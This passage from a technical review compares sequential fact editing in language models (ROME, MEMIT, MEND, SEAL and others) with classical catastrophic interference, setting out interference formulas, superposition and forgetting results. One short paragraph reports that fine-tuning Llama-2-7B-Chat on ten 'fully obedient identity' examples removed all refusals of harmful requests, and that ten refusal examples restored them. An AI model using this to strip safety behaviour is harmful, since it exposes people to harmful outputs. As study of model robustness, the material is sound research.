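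Yang and colleagues compared the standard test with a more realistic one. They put an instruction before the question, let the model continue from its own output until it stopped naturally, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the result. They tested six editors on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b: ROME with the corrected code, MEMIT, MEND, GRACE, WISE (which stores edits in a side memory) and FT-M (a form of fine-tuning that trains only on the words of the answer). For single edits, the average success rate was about 96% on the standard test. On the realistic test, it was 38.9% for QAEdit, 43.8% for zsRE and 55.7% for CounterFact.

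Researchers changed one part of the test at a time on Llama-3-8b to find out which differences mattered. With an instruction before the question, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score from 93.0% to 85.1% and WISE's from 83.8% to 59.2%. Letting the model write past the length of the correct answer had a larger effect on ROME, lowering its score from 78.3% to 55.6% with the instruction and from 95.4% to 47.8% without it. Some edited models gave the right name, such as Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, and then kept repeating it. Others added something false or irrelevant.

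The judge had instructions to mark repeated answers as incorrect. The realistic score therefore falls both when the model lacks the fact and when it doesn't stop after completing the answer. Either failure would dissatisfy a user, but the second is weaker evidence of whether the edit stored the fact.

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits in sequence. On the realistic QAEdit test, the average success rate across all editors and models was 9.3%. FT-M accounted for most of that, with an average of 40.5%, while the other five averaged about 3%. ROME scored 0.1% on each model. It got no more than 11.4% on the standard test either, so strict scoring doesn't explain this result. FT-M had the highest success rate, but its locality by the realistic measure was only 7.2% on Llama-2-7b-chat, 20.4% on Mistral-7b and 0.4% on Llama-3-8b. GRACE had perfect locality but retained only about 2% of its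 edits.

The gap between ROME's failure here and the 97.92% efficacy that the same corrected code achieved after 5,000 edits to GPT-J comes partly from the measures. A model can assign a higher probability to "baseball" than to "basketball" and still write neither. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits with CounterFact facts, ROME scored between 26.5% and 48.4% on the standard token-matching test, depending on the model, and between 2.2% and 13.1% on the realistic test. The models also differ, and none of these studies ran both measures on the same edited model, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

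Two results from Li and colleagues are harder to reconcile with other work. They found Llama2-7B unharmed by 1,000 MEND edits, whereas Yang and colleagues measured zero success and zero locality for MEND on the chat version of that model. Li and colleagues also reported an MMLU score of zero after 100 GRACE edits, although GRACE does not alter the model's weights and had perfect locality in the QAEdit tests. Differences in settings or implementation may explain the discrepancies. Li and colleagues note that results depend heavily on each method's settings.

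Batching helped MEMIT but hurt FT-M. MEMIT did best when it inserted all 1,000 facts in one update, and its score fell sharply as the batches became smaller. Ratcliff and Murre had seen a similar advantage for items learned in groups. FT-M did best with one fact at a time, possibly because it minimizes the total error over a batch and can neglect individual facts. Neither method scored above 30% at any batch size after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8b.

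In a smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 100 facts into Llama-3-8b in five batches of 20, and retested every earlier batch after each new one. The first batch's success rate started high but dropped sharply as they added more batches. Later batches had lower success rates from the start. The model was losing old edits and becoming harder to edit, as GPT-J had under ROME.

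### Models that write their own updates

The forgetting also occurs with methods that train the model instead of calculating a change to one or a few matrices. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, SEAL, in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. The model reads a passage and writes its own training material, such as a list of the passage's implications. Ordinary training on this text then updates the model through LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They call the material a "self-edit", but it teaches the contents of a whole passage rather than one chosen fact.

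SEAL uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach a model to write its own training material. The model writes several versions, and Zweiger and colleagues reinforce the one that best improves its answers to questions about the passage. They tested Qwen2.5-7B without showing it the passage again. It answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training, 33.5% after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training on the passage and its own material. With material written by the much larger GPT-4.1 instead, it answered 46.3% correctly.

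They then gave the model eight passages in sequence, updating it after each one and retesting it on all the earlier passages. Its performance on the earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse completely. Nothing in SEAL's training rewarded the model for retaining old material, so the experiment measures how much it forgets without any protection. Eight updates are too few to rule out a later collapse.

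When the model instead learned 200 passages together in one training run, it answered 43.8% of the questions about them, only slightly less than when it learned a single passage. McCloskey and Cohen's network likewise learned all its sums when training mixed them together. Both networks could store all the material, and the interference came from learning it in sequence.

### What the studies test

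The studies cover different combinations of models, edit counts and abilities.

| Study | Models | Edits in sequence | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, first study | GPT2-XL, GPT-J | 1,000; more with MEMIT | New and earlier edits, neighboring facts, four language tasks |
| Gupta and colleagues, corrected ROME | GPT2-XL, GPT-J | 5,000 | Edits, neighboring facts, the same four tasks |
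| Gu and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B, LLaMA-2 7B | Up to 20 with ROME | Eight tasks, including reasoning, dialogue and summarization |
| Li and colleagues | Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT2-XL, Pythia up to 12B | Up to 1,000; 10,000 in one test | General knowledge, reasoning, arithmetic, reading, safety |
| Yang and colleagues, QAEdit | Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b, Llama-3-8b | 1,000 | Edited facts and unrelated answers, under two kinds of scoring |
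| Zweiger and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | Questions about earlier passages |

MEMIT did no better when Jung and colleagues tested it in 2026, but some newer editors designed for sequential use still work after 10,000 edits or more.

No model in the table has more than 12 billion weights, and as of late 2026 all of them are several generations old. Larger models did better with ROME but not with MEMIT, so these results are not a sound basis for extrapolating to the models that developers now deploy. The studies also test a narrow range of abilities. Most tests call for a short answer or a choice among a few options, and no study checks whether an edited model can still write a working program.

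## Is the mechanism the same?

French traced forgetting in small networks to how much a new item's hidden pattern overlaps with an old one's and how wrong the network is about the new item. Both quantities also appear in the formulas that ROME and MEMIT use to edit a language model. Researchers can use those formulas to calculate how much damage an edit should do and compare the result with existing measurements.

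### A matrix as a memory

ROME and MEMIT are based on the linear associative memory, a model that Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each described in 1972. It stores pairs of vectors (*k*, *v*) in a single matrix *W* and recalls *v* from *k* by computing *Wk* = *v*. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix of a feed-forward network as such a memory.

Suppose the memory should return *v* for a key but returns something else. The residual is *r* = *v* − *Wk*. The simplest way to correct the matrix, known as the delta rule, adds η*rk*ᵀ to it, where η is the learning rate. For any old key *j*, this correction changes the output by

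η*r* (*k*ᵀ*j*)

The term *k*ᵀ*j* is the dot product of the two keys, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. When the keys are at right angles, it is zero and the old output does not change. Otherwise, the old output moves by the error times the overlap.

Backpropagation changes the output layer of a small network in almost the same way, with one extra factor for each output unit's response curve. The formula also agrees with French's reading of the four-unit example, since the third unit contributes 0.90 of the two patterns' dot product of 0.96. Ordinary training of a language model fits the formula too, at least approximately. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole model as one associative memory and shows that a training step on a new fact adds a matrix of this form, as long as the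 keys stay fixed.

### The formulas for an edit

In terms of the residual, ROME's update is

Δ = *r* (*C*₀⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*₀⁻¹*k*)

Here *C*₀ = *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, where the columns of *K*₀ are the old keys. Of all the changes that store the new value exactly, this one has the smallest total squared effect on the outputs for those keys. Multiplying it by an old key *j* gives the interference:

Δ*j* = *r* × (*k*ᵀ*C*₀⁻¹*j*) / (*k*ᵀ*C*₀⁻¹*k*)

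The fraction is a weighted form of key overlap. It equals 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that the edit does not affect. *C*₀⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that are common in old keys and more to directions that are rare in them. If *C*₀ is the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally, the fraction becomes the plain dot product divided by the squared length of *k*. In that case, ROME makes in one step the change that the delta rule would reach after many repetitions.

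For MEMIT, with the new keys as the columns of *K*₁ and their residuals as the columns of *R*, the update is

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ (*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Because this is a best overall fit, MEMIT may fall slightly short of each new value. Meng and colleagues compute *C*₀ as the average of *kk*ᵀ over sampled keys, multiplied by a weight that is typically 15,000. For a single edit, the formula gives an old key the same fraction *k*ᵀ*C*₀⁻¹*j*, but divides it by 1 + *k*ᵀ*C*₀⁻¹*k*. The edited key also receives proportionally less, so MEMIT disturbs an old key exactly as much as ROME does relative to the strength of the edit.

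*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) tested how much the difference matters in practice by restricting both ROME and MEMIT to one layer. After single edits to GPT-J, both scored 100% on efficacy, and the neighborhood scores were 81.94% for ROME and 82.06% for MEMIT.

The interference formula also appears outside model editing. *Memory by Design* (2026) derives a ratio of the same form for layers that write associations into a matrix while they process text, and calls it "confusion".

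### Two old keys and one edit

A two-dimensional memory is enough to show what *C*₀ can and can't do. Suppose the edit's key is (0.6, 0.8) and the memory holds old facts under the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table gives the share of the residual that reaches each old key.

| Preservation covariance | Old key (1, 0) | Old key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: both directions count equally | 0.60 | 0.80 |
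| diag(4, 1): the sample holds four keys at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1) | 0.21 | 1.10 |

In the second row, *C*₀⁻¹ divides the first entry of the edit's key by 4, which gives (0.15, 0.8). The denominator is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.73. The shares are therefore 0.15/0.73 and 0.8/0.73.

Protecting (1, 0) increases the disturbance at (0, 1), whatever formula is used. The edit's key is a mixture of the two old keys, so the shares of the residual that reach them, *a* and *b*, must satisfy 0.6*a* + 0.8*b* = 1 for the edit to work. Shielding (1, 0) completely would raise the share at (0, 1) to 1.25. ROME still protects (1, 0) because four of the five sampled keys are there and only one is at (0, 1). This reduces the squared disturbance, summed over the five keys, from 2.08 to 1.37 times the squared residual.

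Keys in a real model have far more dimensions. In GPT-2 XL they have 6,400 entries, so an edit can often act mainly along directions that the old keys hardly use. But *C*₀ still works as a kind of rehearsal that covers only what the sample contains, so anything whose keys are rare in Wikipedia text is in the same position as (0, 1).

### Why the order of edits matters

The same arithmetic shows how one edit can erase most of another. If *C*₀ is the identity and the memory returns a single number and its weights start at zero, storing +1 under the key (1, 0) sets the weights to (1, 0). The second edit should store −1 under (0.6, 0.8), where the memory currently returns 0.6, so the residual is −1.6. ROME adds −1.6 × (0.6, 0.8), and the weights become (0.04, −1.28). The memory now returns −1 for the second key, as intended, but its output for the first key has dropped from 1 to 0.04.

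Yet the memory can hold both, just as McCloskey and Cohen's adding network could hold both sets of sums. The weights (1, −2) return exactly +1 and −1, and a joint update would find them because it accounts for the overlap between the two new keys. But the joint solution lies farther from the starting weights than the sequential result does, so it can do more harm to whatever else the matrix stores. That may be why MEMIT and MEND damaged general abilities more as Gu and colleagues inserted larger batches.

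In sequential use, the original MEMIT calculates every update with a *C*₀ that leaves out the earlier edits, so nothing in the formula protects them. If interference between edits destroys them, an editor that accounts for the overlap should preserve them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such an editor in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. It keeps a running total of past keys and, for a single layer, produces the same weights after every edit as one joint update would have. They applied 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, one at a time. At the end, the model still gave the new answer for 91.3% of them, and its MMLU score was 70.5%, down from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits.

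This is about the best evidence available that interference between edits, rather than a lack of space, causes the losses. However, the editor still changed most answers to supposedly unrelated prompts within the first 1,000 edits. Locality was only 11.3% at that point and 8.8% after 10,000 edits.

### How disturbances add up

A fact's stored value can move without the model losing the fact. The model's answer changes only when the right answer loses its margin, meaning its lead over the closest rival. Suppose a stored answer has a margin of 1 and each edit shifts that margin by 0.05.

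If all the shifts push against the right answer, they add up, and the answer becomes wrong after 1/0.05 = 20 edits. If each shift is as likely to help as to hurt, most of them cancel. The typical drift then grows with the square root of the number of edits and reaches the margin after (1/0.05)² = 400 edits. Even then, only about one in six such answers would be wrong, because half drift in the harmless direction and many of the rest have not drifted far enough.

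Real disturbances probably combine random shifts with a small common push. The push can be hard to detect at first, but its total effect eventually exceeds the random drift. With random shifts of 0.05 and a steady push of 0.005 per edit, the accumulated push equals the random drift after 100 edits and uses up the whole margin after 200.

So it matters a great deal whether disturbances line up, and Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out when they do in ordinary fine-tuning, though not in editing. In their account, every key combines a component shared by all facts with a part specific to one fact. When the answers to the new facts all come from one region of the vocabulary, the errors on those facts align, and training pushes every old fact the same way through the shared component. When the new answers are spread over the whole vocabulary,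 the pushes largely cancel. The fact-specific parts overlap weakly and with varying sign, so they cause a slower drift.

Palit and colleagues found that the two kinds of drift looked different in their experiments. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new ones, whose answers all came from a region that some of the old facts never used. Recall of those old facts collapsed, partly recovered without further training on them, and then slowly eroded. Subtracting the average shift from the model's output scores removed the collapse but not the erosion, so the aligned drift had hidden the old facts without erasing them.

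They found the same collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, using facts from CounterFact that the model already answered correctly. Its recall of these facts recovered when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned answers, but not when they were about real products, where the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer. In both cases, removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

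Editors differ from fine-tuning here in two ways. The first is *C*₀, which helps protect old facts. If all keys share a component, the sampled keys share it too, and the formula discounts it heavily. For example, if keys have 1,000 entries and the shared component accounts for half of their squared length, two keys have a plain overlap of about 0.5. Their weighted overlap averages about 0.001, with random variation of about 0.03 either way. ROME and MEMIT should therefore be much less prone to aligned disturbances than plain gradient descent. The second difference is bad for old facts. In fine-tuning, continued practice on the new facts undid the common shift, but an editor writes each fact only once, without further practice.

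MEND, which has no preservation covariance, does seem to produce aligned changes. In *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied ten MEND edits in sequence to BLIP2-OPT, a model that takes both images and text. Successive weight changes mostly pointed in similar directions and increasingly concentrated on the same small set of weights. This evidence is limited because it covers only ten edits to one model with one editor.

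### Facts in superposition

If every fact had a key at right angles to all the others (after the weighting by *C*₀), editing one fact would not affect the others. This is impossible once a layer stores more facts than its keys have dimensions. The layer can still store them under keys that are nearly at right angles, which researchers call superposition, but the facts then interfere with each other a little.

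Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured the weighted overlap between every pair of 128 CounterFact subjects. They did this in every layer of eleven models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families, with between about 100 million and 13 billion weights. The overlap was never zero for every pair. Most values were very close to zero, positive and negative values balanced out, and a few pairs overlapped far more than expected under a normal distribution. In larger models of the same family, the values clustered more tightly around zero.

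In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, most pairs of weighted keys were at angles near 90 degrees. The unweighted keys showed no such tendency, as one would expect if they share a large common component.

Hu and colleagues conclude that interference accumulates linearly until the model fails, but their data suggest slower growth. The overlaps average zero, so the disturbances have random signs, and their total grows with the square root of the number of edits unless something else aligns them. Linear growth is the worst case, as Liu and colleagues prove for the weights themselves when an editor ignores earlier edits.

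The few large overlaps may do more harm than the many small ones. A fact that receives 95% of the residual from one edit is lost at once, while a fact that receives 5% from each edit may not change for hundreds of edits. Hu and colleagues give the example of the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, whose overlap in the first layer exceeded 0.95 in four models and reached 1.00 in GPT-J. They report that if an edit in that layer changes Mayakovsky's native language to French, the model also outputs French for Bukovsky. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J.

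Hu and colleagues suspect that such pairs are closely related in the model's knowledge. The names may instead simply share a last token. In GPT-J, each feed-forward network runs in parallel with attention, so in the first layer the key depends only on the name's last token. "Mayakovsky" and "Bukovsky" end in the same letters, and both version numbers end in ".1". If the last tokens are identical, the keys must be too, regardless of what knowledge the model stores about the poets or operating systems. Editing methods normally change later layers, where attention has already added information from the rest of the name. The perfect overlaps in the first layer are therefore weak evidence about edits made in practice, though they do show what happens to two facts that share a key.

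These measurements show that the condition for interference holds in every model tested. Hu and colleagues call superposition the "fundamental reason" that lifelong editing fails, but establishing that requires measuring the interference itself and checking whether it predicts the loss.

### Noise that builds up over edits

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, measured how much the other edits add to the output for each edited fact. For each fact, they compared the squared size of the output change that all the edits together produce at its key with that of the change its own edit produces alone. They called the difference superimposed noise and averaged it over the facts.

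The noise rose with the number of edits in GPT2-XL under both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a newer method that confines updates to the null space of the old keys. It also rose in Llama3-8B, where MEMIT produced so much noise that Cao and colleagues left it off the graph. Success on the edited facts fell as the noise rose, slowly at first and then sharply once the noise passed a certain level. Margins would produce this kind of threshold, because many answers would stay correct for a while as the disturbance grew and then fail at around the same time. But noise and failure both increase with the number of edits, so their correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other.

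The noise is a sum of products of two factors. The weighted overlap between keys determines how strongly a prompt activates the wrong edits, and the overlap between residuals determines whether those edits reinforce or cancel each other. AlphaEdit had much less key overlap than MEMIT and lasted longer, but it still declined. When Cao and colleagues also kept new residuals at right angles to earlier ones, editing performance improved by 16.8% over the best competing method. This result supports a causal role for interference more directly than the graphs do, because they intervened on one factor and the edits survived better.

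The simple estimate of 20 or 400 edits leaves out a feedback loop. An editor calculates each residual from the current weights. Once earlier edits have distorted the layer's outputs, the next residual has to be larger to reach its target, and a larger residual disturbs everything else more. Measurements in *AdaEdit* (Li and Chu, 2025) fit this pattern. As MEMIT edits were applied to Llama-2 7B, the norm (overall size) of the edited weights rose from 116.6 to 121.7 over the first 100 edits and then to 6,307 by the 500th. The last 400 edits must have added at least 15 each on average, while the first added 0.02. In the MEMIT tests by Li, Liu and colleagues, this model's MMLU score collapsed over the same range of edits.

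Interference with a constant residual can explain gradual forgetting. The feedback plausibly explains why collapse follows, and why the edit that triggers the collapse does not cause one in a fresh model.

### Overlap before training predicts what a model forgets

If key overlap governs forgetting, we should be able to measure the overlap first and predict the damage. Kaplan and colleagues did this with Qwen 2.5-1.5B. They trained it on invented places, each located in a real country, and tested it on places it had already learned. Some of the invented names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the countries and the training procedure were the same for both.

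The model learned all the new facts, whether they were about a million name-like places or a million identifiers. Its accuracy on the known facts dropped by 39 percentage points from its peak with the places and by about 4 with the identifiers. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or with codes hardly changed these figures, so the damage depended on the key and not on the answer. The difference between places and identifiers also counts against the idea that new facts simply use up the model's capacity, because a million identifiers need as much room as a million names.

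Kaplan and colleagues then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before any training, they measured how similar each kind was to real cities inside the model, using cosine similarity, a dot product adjusted for length, where 1 means the same direction. The last column shows the loss on known facts after the model learned 10,000 new ones.

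| Kind of new name | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The ranking matches what French's diagnosis predicts, in a network with 1.5 billion weights and no hand-chosen hidden layer. Kaplan and colleagues chose the names themselves, so the evidence is experimental, not just correlational. However, the kinds of name also differ in other ways. For example, the identifiers all begin the same way, which might help the model distinguish them from real places.

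Their theory predicts more than a ranking. The chance of losing a fact should rise with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with it, and fall with the fact's margin. This amounts to the square-root rule for random disturbances. Taken literally, with the similarities in the table as the overlaps, the theory fails when comparing different numbers of new facts. For a million identifiers with a similarity of 0.45, the product is at least 200,000. For ten thousand name-like places, it can't exceed 10,000, since no similarity is greater than 1. The identifiers should therefore have done far more damage, but they caused a drop of 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places.

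The shared component is the likely cause. Much of the 0.45 may reflect what all subjects of such questions have in common. Kaplan and colleagues spread the new facts evenly over many countries, so pushes through that component should mostly cancel, as they did for Palit and colleagues when the new answers covered the whole vocabulary. The lasting harm would then come from the overlap that remains once the common part is gone, which is close to what *C*₀ leaves in the editors' formula. Kaplan and colleagues present their theory as qualitative and claim only that it predicts orderings.

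All this concerns fine-tuning, and the evidence for editing is less direct. Researchers have measured overlaps in many models and noise under a few editors, but no one has run an exact counterpart of Kaplan's experiment with ROME or MEMIT. The formula gives good reason to expect a similar result, with weighted overlap in place of cosine similarity.

### What the linear picture leaves out

For ROME, the interference formula is exact for the output of the edited matrix. The key is computed after the feed-forward network's nonlinear step, so the matrix that ROME edits acts on it linearly. ROME also does not change any earlier layer, so a given prompt produces the same key at that layer before and after any number of edits. In the small networks of 1989, by contrast, backpropagation also changed the connections into the hidden layer, so the keys changed during training.

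MEMIT lies somewhere in between because it edits several layers. Rerunning the model after each layer accounts for the shifted keys of facts in the current batch, but not for those of older facts, which also shift. Liu and colleagues' guarantee for their editor has the same gap. It holds for a single layer, or for several layers with independent targets, but may fail when changes in one layer alter the keys of the next. The editor still worked well in their tests.

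Spreading the change over several layers can still help. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli found that MEMIT could write up to 1,024 facts into one layer of GPT2-XL and 4,096 into one layer of GPT-J before performance suffered. Using several layers helped with larger batches. In Llama-2-7b, the limit for one layer was only 256 facts, and using more layers did not help.

The edited layer's output passes through many more nonlinear steps before the model answers, and these can hide or undo a disturbance. The recovery that Palit and colleagues observed depends on normalization, which rescales a vector to a fixed length at several points in a transformer. In their simplified model, a shift in one direction shrinks the rest of the vector, including the components that distinguish one fact from another. Once the new facts depend on those components, training reduces the shift. Without normalization,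 the model never recovered the old facts. A sum of residuals and overlaps can't show these effects because it gives only the change in one layer's output, and whether the model's answer changes depends on the rest of the network.

The keys also move during fine-tuning, although Kaplan and colleagues hold them fixed in their derivation. They measured a drift of about 11% in the internal representations of known places while the model learned name-like places, and about 5% while it learned identifiers. The representations also moved relative to one another. If repeated multi-layer edits have a similar effect, a preservation covariance calculated once from the original model protects keys that the edited model no longer produces.

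## Where does the comparison break down?

McCloskey and Cohen's network had learned only the ones addition facts before it was trained on the twos. A language model has learned far more before anyone edits it, and some of the classical experiments suggest that this prior learning should protect it from interference.

### Pretraining protects against items that fit

In 1993 McRae and Hetherington reported that catastrophic interference disappears when a network first trains on a random sample from a structured domain. If the domain is regular enough, the network learns its regularities from the sample. Later items then closely resemble earlier ones and require little change to the weights. French noted in the workshop report that Hetherington also found that new items overlap less in the hidden layer of a pretrained network than in that of an untrained one.

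Brousse and Smolensky, in *Virtual Memories and Massive Generalization in Connectionist Combinatorial Learning*, had seen a similar effect. They trained a small network to reproduce 50 six-letter strings, with a fixed random pattern of eight bits for each letter. The network could then reproduce about 10,000 new strings. They also looked for "virtual memories", new strings that the network could learn in five presentations or fewer without errors on the original 50. They estimated that there were 2.8 million, under 1% of the 309 million possible strings, though the limit of five presentations makes this a low estimate. In networks trained on four-letter strings, random bit patterns were only about a tenth as likely to be virtual memories. The definition applies to one new string at a time, so the count doesn't show how many strings a network could add in sequence.

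Prior training also helps modern networks. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that large pretrained networks resist forgetting significantly better than networks that start from random weights. In simulations by the psychologist McClelland, a network rapidly learned new information without interference if the information was consistent with what it had already learned.

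Many edits don't meet that condition. CounterFact, for example, consists of statements to which the model assigns low probability. Hetherington and Seidenberg describe a classical case close to such an edit. After 250 training passes through 2,897 one-syllable words, a network pronounced TINT correctly. It then trained on PINT alone, which has the same spelling pattern but a different vowel, and its error on TINT rose over the next 20 trials. Pretraining had not prevented interference from an exception, but two more trials on TINT were enough to bring the error below its starting level.

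### Edits that contradict what the model has learned

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied how an edit affects a structure that a model has learned. They invented 2,048 entities, arranged them in three different rings, and trained a small transformer on statements about which entity lies one to four steps from another. The model could combine steps in ways it had not seen in training, and its internal vectors for the entities also formed rings.

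In such a world, a false statement about one neighbor conflicts with many true ones. When a ROME edit placed a neighbor one step from its correct position, the model's recall of facts fell by about 2 percentage points. An error of two steps lowered recall by about 67 points, and an error of three or four steps lowered it by about 75. Larger errors also distorted the rings in the model's internal vectors more, an effect Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering. They found the same relationship with other editing methods, so ROME's coding error does not explain it.

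In one comparison, the same fact was edited to several false answers at different distances from the true one. The prompt, and therefore the key, stayed the same, so the extra harm must have come from the residual. French identified the size of the output error as one of the two causes of forgetting, and here the learned structure helps determine how large that error is.

But falsehood can't be the whole explanation. When Nishi and colleagues used ROME to correct facts the model had learned wrongly, its recall still fell by about 22 points on average, eleven times the loss from a one-step falsehood. A correction agrees with the ring but still conflicts with what the model's weights produce for that prompt. The results varied widely, and some corrections left the ring almost intact. In tests on full-sized models, the QAEdit edits also replaced wrong answers with true ones, yet after 1,000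 of them most editing methods had almost no success.

Nishi and colleagues found similar damage in Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose vectors for the months of the year form a ring. They used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to calendar facts, such as which month comes eight months after January. They varied only how far the false answers were from the true ones. As that distance grew from one month to three, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the MMLU exam, gradually fell. But all 36 edits involved the same twelve months, so their keys probably overlapped far more than those of randomly chosen facts would.

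### Editors that force a full fit

Another possible reason is how editors work. During pretraining, each text changes the weights only a little, and later texts can correct the result. An editor has to make the model give the new answer immediately, and it often changes the model much more than this requires.

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang et al., 2026) measured how much more probable the new answer was than the old one after editing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit and two newer methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit. With AlphaEdit, the new answer's log probability was higher by an average of 14.40, which makes it about 1.8 million times as probable. The difference was 8.17 with RLEdit and 2.95 with UltraEdit. The log probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated questions shifted by 6.32, 4.71 and 2.46, respectively. The editors differ in many other ways, so three data points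 don't prove that the stronger fit caused the larger shift. But the interference formula predicts this order, because the disturbance is proportional to the residual.

The 1989 networks also trained until they met a strict criterion, so a full fit is not new. But backpropagation could also move a new item's hidden pattern away from an old one, whereas ROME can't change the keys. If a new fact's key is close to an old fact's key, the two keys stay close.

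The more an edit contradicts what the model computes, the larger its residual, and the editor forces nearly all of that residual into the weights at once.

### Replacing a fact and adding one

Barnes and Underwood's volunteers learned two answers to each syllable, and each answer remained correct for its own list. McCloskey and Cohen's version of the task kept both answers correct by including an input that indicated the list. The prompt "The Space Needle is in" has no such indicator. An edit that changes the answer from Seattle to Paris is meant to remove the old answer, but that loss would have counted as forgetting in the 1989 studies.

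Sometimes the wording of a question serves as the list indicator. After an edit updates a country's head of government, for example, the model should still give the old name when asked who held the office in 2020, and failing to do so would be a real loss of knowledge.

Adding a fact about an unfamiliar subject is more like learning a second list with new syllables, which psychologists write as A–B followed by C–D. No old answer needs to change, so the share of old answers the model keeps is a sound measure of forgetting. That measure can mislead when edits replace existing facts. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly and a developer replaces 10 of the facts. If 90 of the original answers remain, all 10 edits may have worked with no other facts lost, or all 10 may have failed while the model lost 10 other facts. To tell these cases apart, a test has to score the edited facts and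 the other facts separately.

Model editing also has to deal with facts that depend on the edited one. Nishi and colleagues imagine an edit that makes Reggie Miller the most valuable player of the 1998 NBA season instead of Michael Jordan. They point out that there is no agreed answer on whether the edited model should still place Jordan's team in that year's finals. Test designers therefore have to decide in advance whether to count a change here as a welcome consequence or an unwanted side effect. Adding a fact about a new subject raises this problem much less often.

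Much of the evidence on fine-tuning comes from adding new information, such as the invented places used by Kaplan and colleagues. Most edits from CounterFact, and all those that correct a model's mistakes, replace information the model already has. Further testing is needed to establish whether results from one kind of study apply to the other.

### Savings, or how to find a hidden memory

When a network gives the wrong answer, it may have lost the fact, or it may still store the fact in a form it can't use. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced a way to detect memories that a person can no longer recall, by measuring how much faster the person relearns the material. If someone needed 20 readings to learn a list and later needs 15 to relearn it, psychologists call the 25% reduction "savings".

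Hetherington and Seidenberg applied the idea to the adding network. After training it on the ones and then the twos, they trained it on a mixture of the ones and the threes, which were similarly difficult but new to the network. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five. But over those first five passes, the network performed about as well on the threes. It did clearly better on the ones only over the first 25 passes as a whole. Much of the rapid recovery must therefore have come from general skills, such as the code for digits, that helped with both sets. The advantage of the ones over the threes is a better measure of what the network remembered about the ones than the recovery alone.

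In a stricter test, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025, *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*) trained a language model on details such as the birthdays and employers of 100,000 invented people. They then taught it to answer questions about these people, and afterward about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps on the new people, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

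Zheng and colleagues then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions for one pass and tested them on the other half. If the model had lost the facts, practice on the first half could not have restored the answers to the second. Copies retrained from the 150-step point answered nearly all the remaining questions correctly, and even those retrained from the end of training on the new people got 96% right. The model had kept the facts but lost what Zheng and colleagues call task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge to the task. They call this spurious forgetting.

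They traced the loss of accuracy on the old questions mainly to the lowest layers. The first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the original training on those questions had, apparently undoing its effect. Keeping the lowest layers fixed raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried reached at most 22%.

A trained behavior can disappear and return in the same way. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity reduced its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to zero. Training on ten refusals brought the rate back to about 99%.

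The common push that Palit and colleagues described can explain how facts survive such a drop. Even when recall in their simplified memory was lowest, the correct answer for most old facts still ranked first among answers from its own half of the vocabulary. The model gave the wrong answer because every candidate from the other half had gained an advantage.

Both studies used ordinary fine-tuning to add facts about new people. Neither tested whether a model could be recovered after collapsing under ROME or MEMIT, where the edited weights may have grown many times larger. Their results therefore don't establish that such a model still holds its old facts intact.

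### Does an edit remove the old answer?

With replacements, the worry is often the reverse, that the old answer survives. Gu and colleagues tested for this by asking edited models to choose between the old and new answers, sometimes with "uncertain" as a third option. In their example of what they call surface compliance, an edited model gives the new answer, "DC Universe", when asked directly but picks the old one, "New Gods", from a list.

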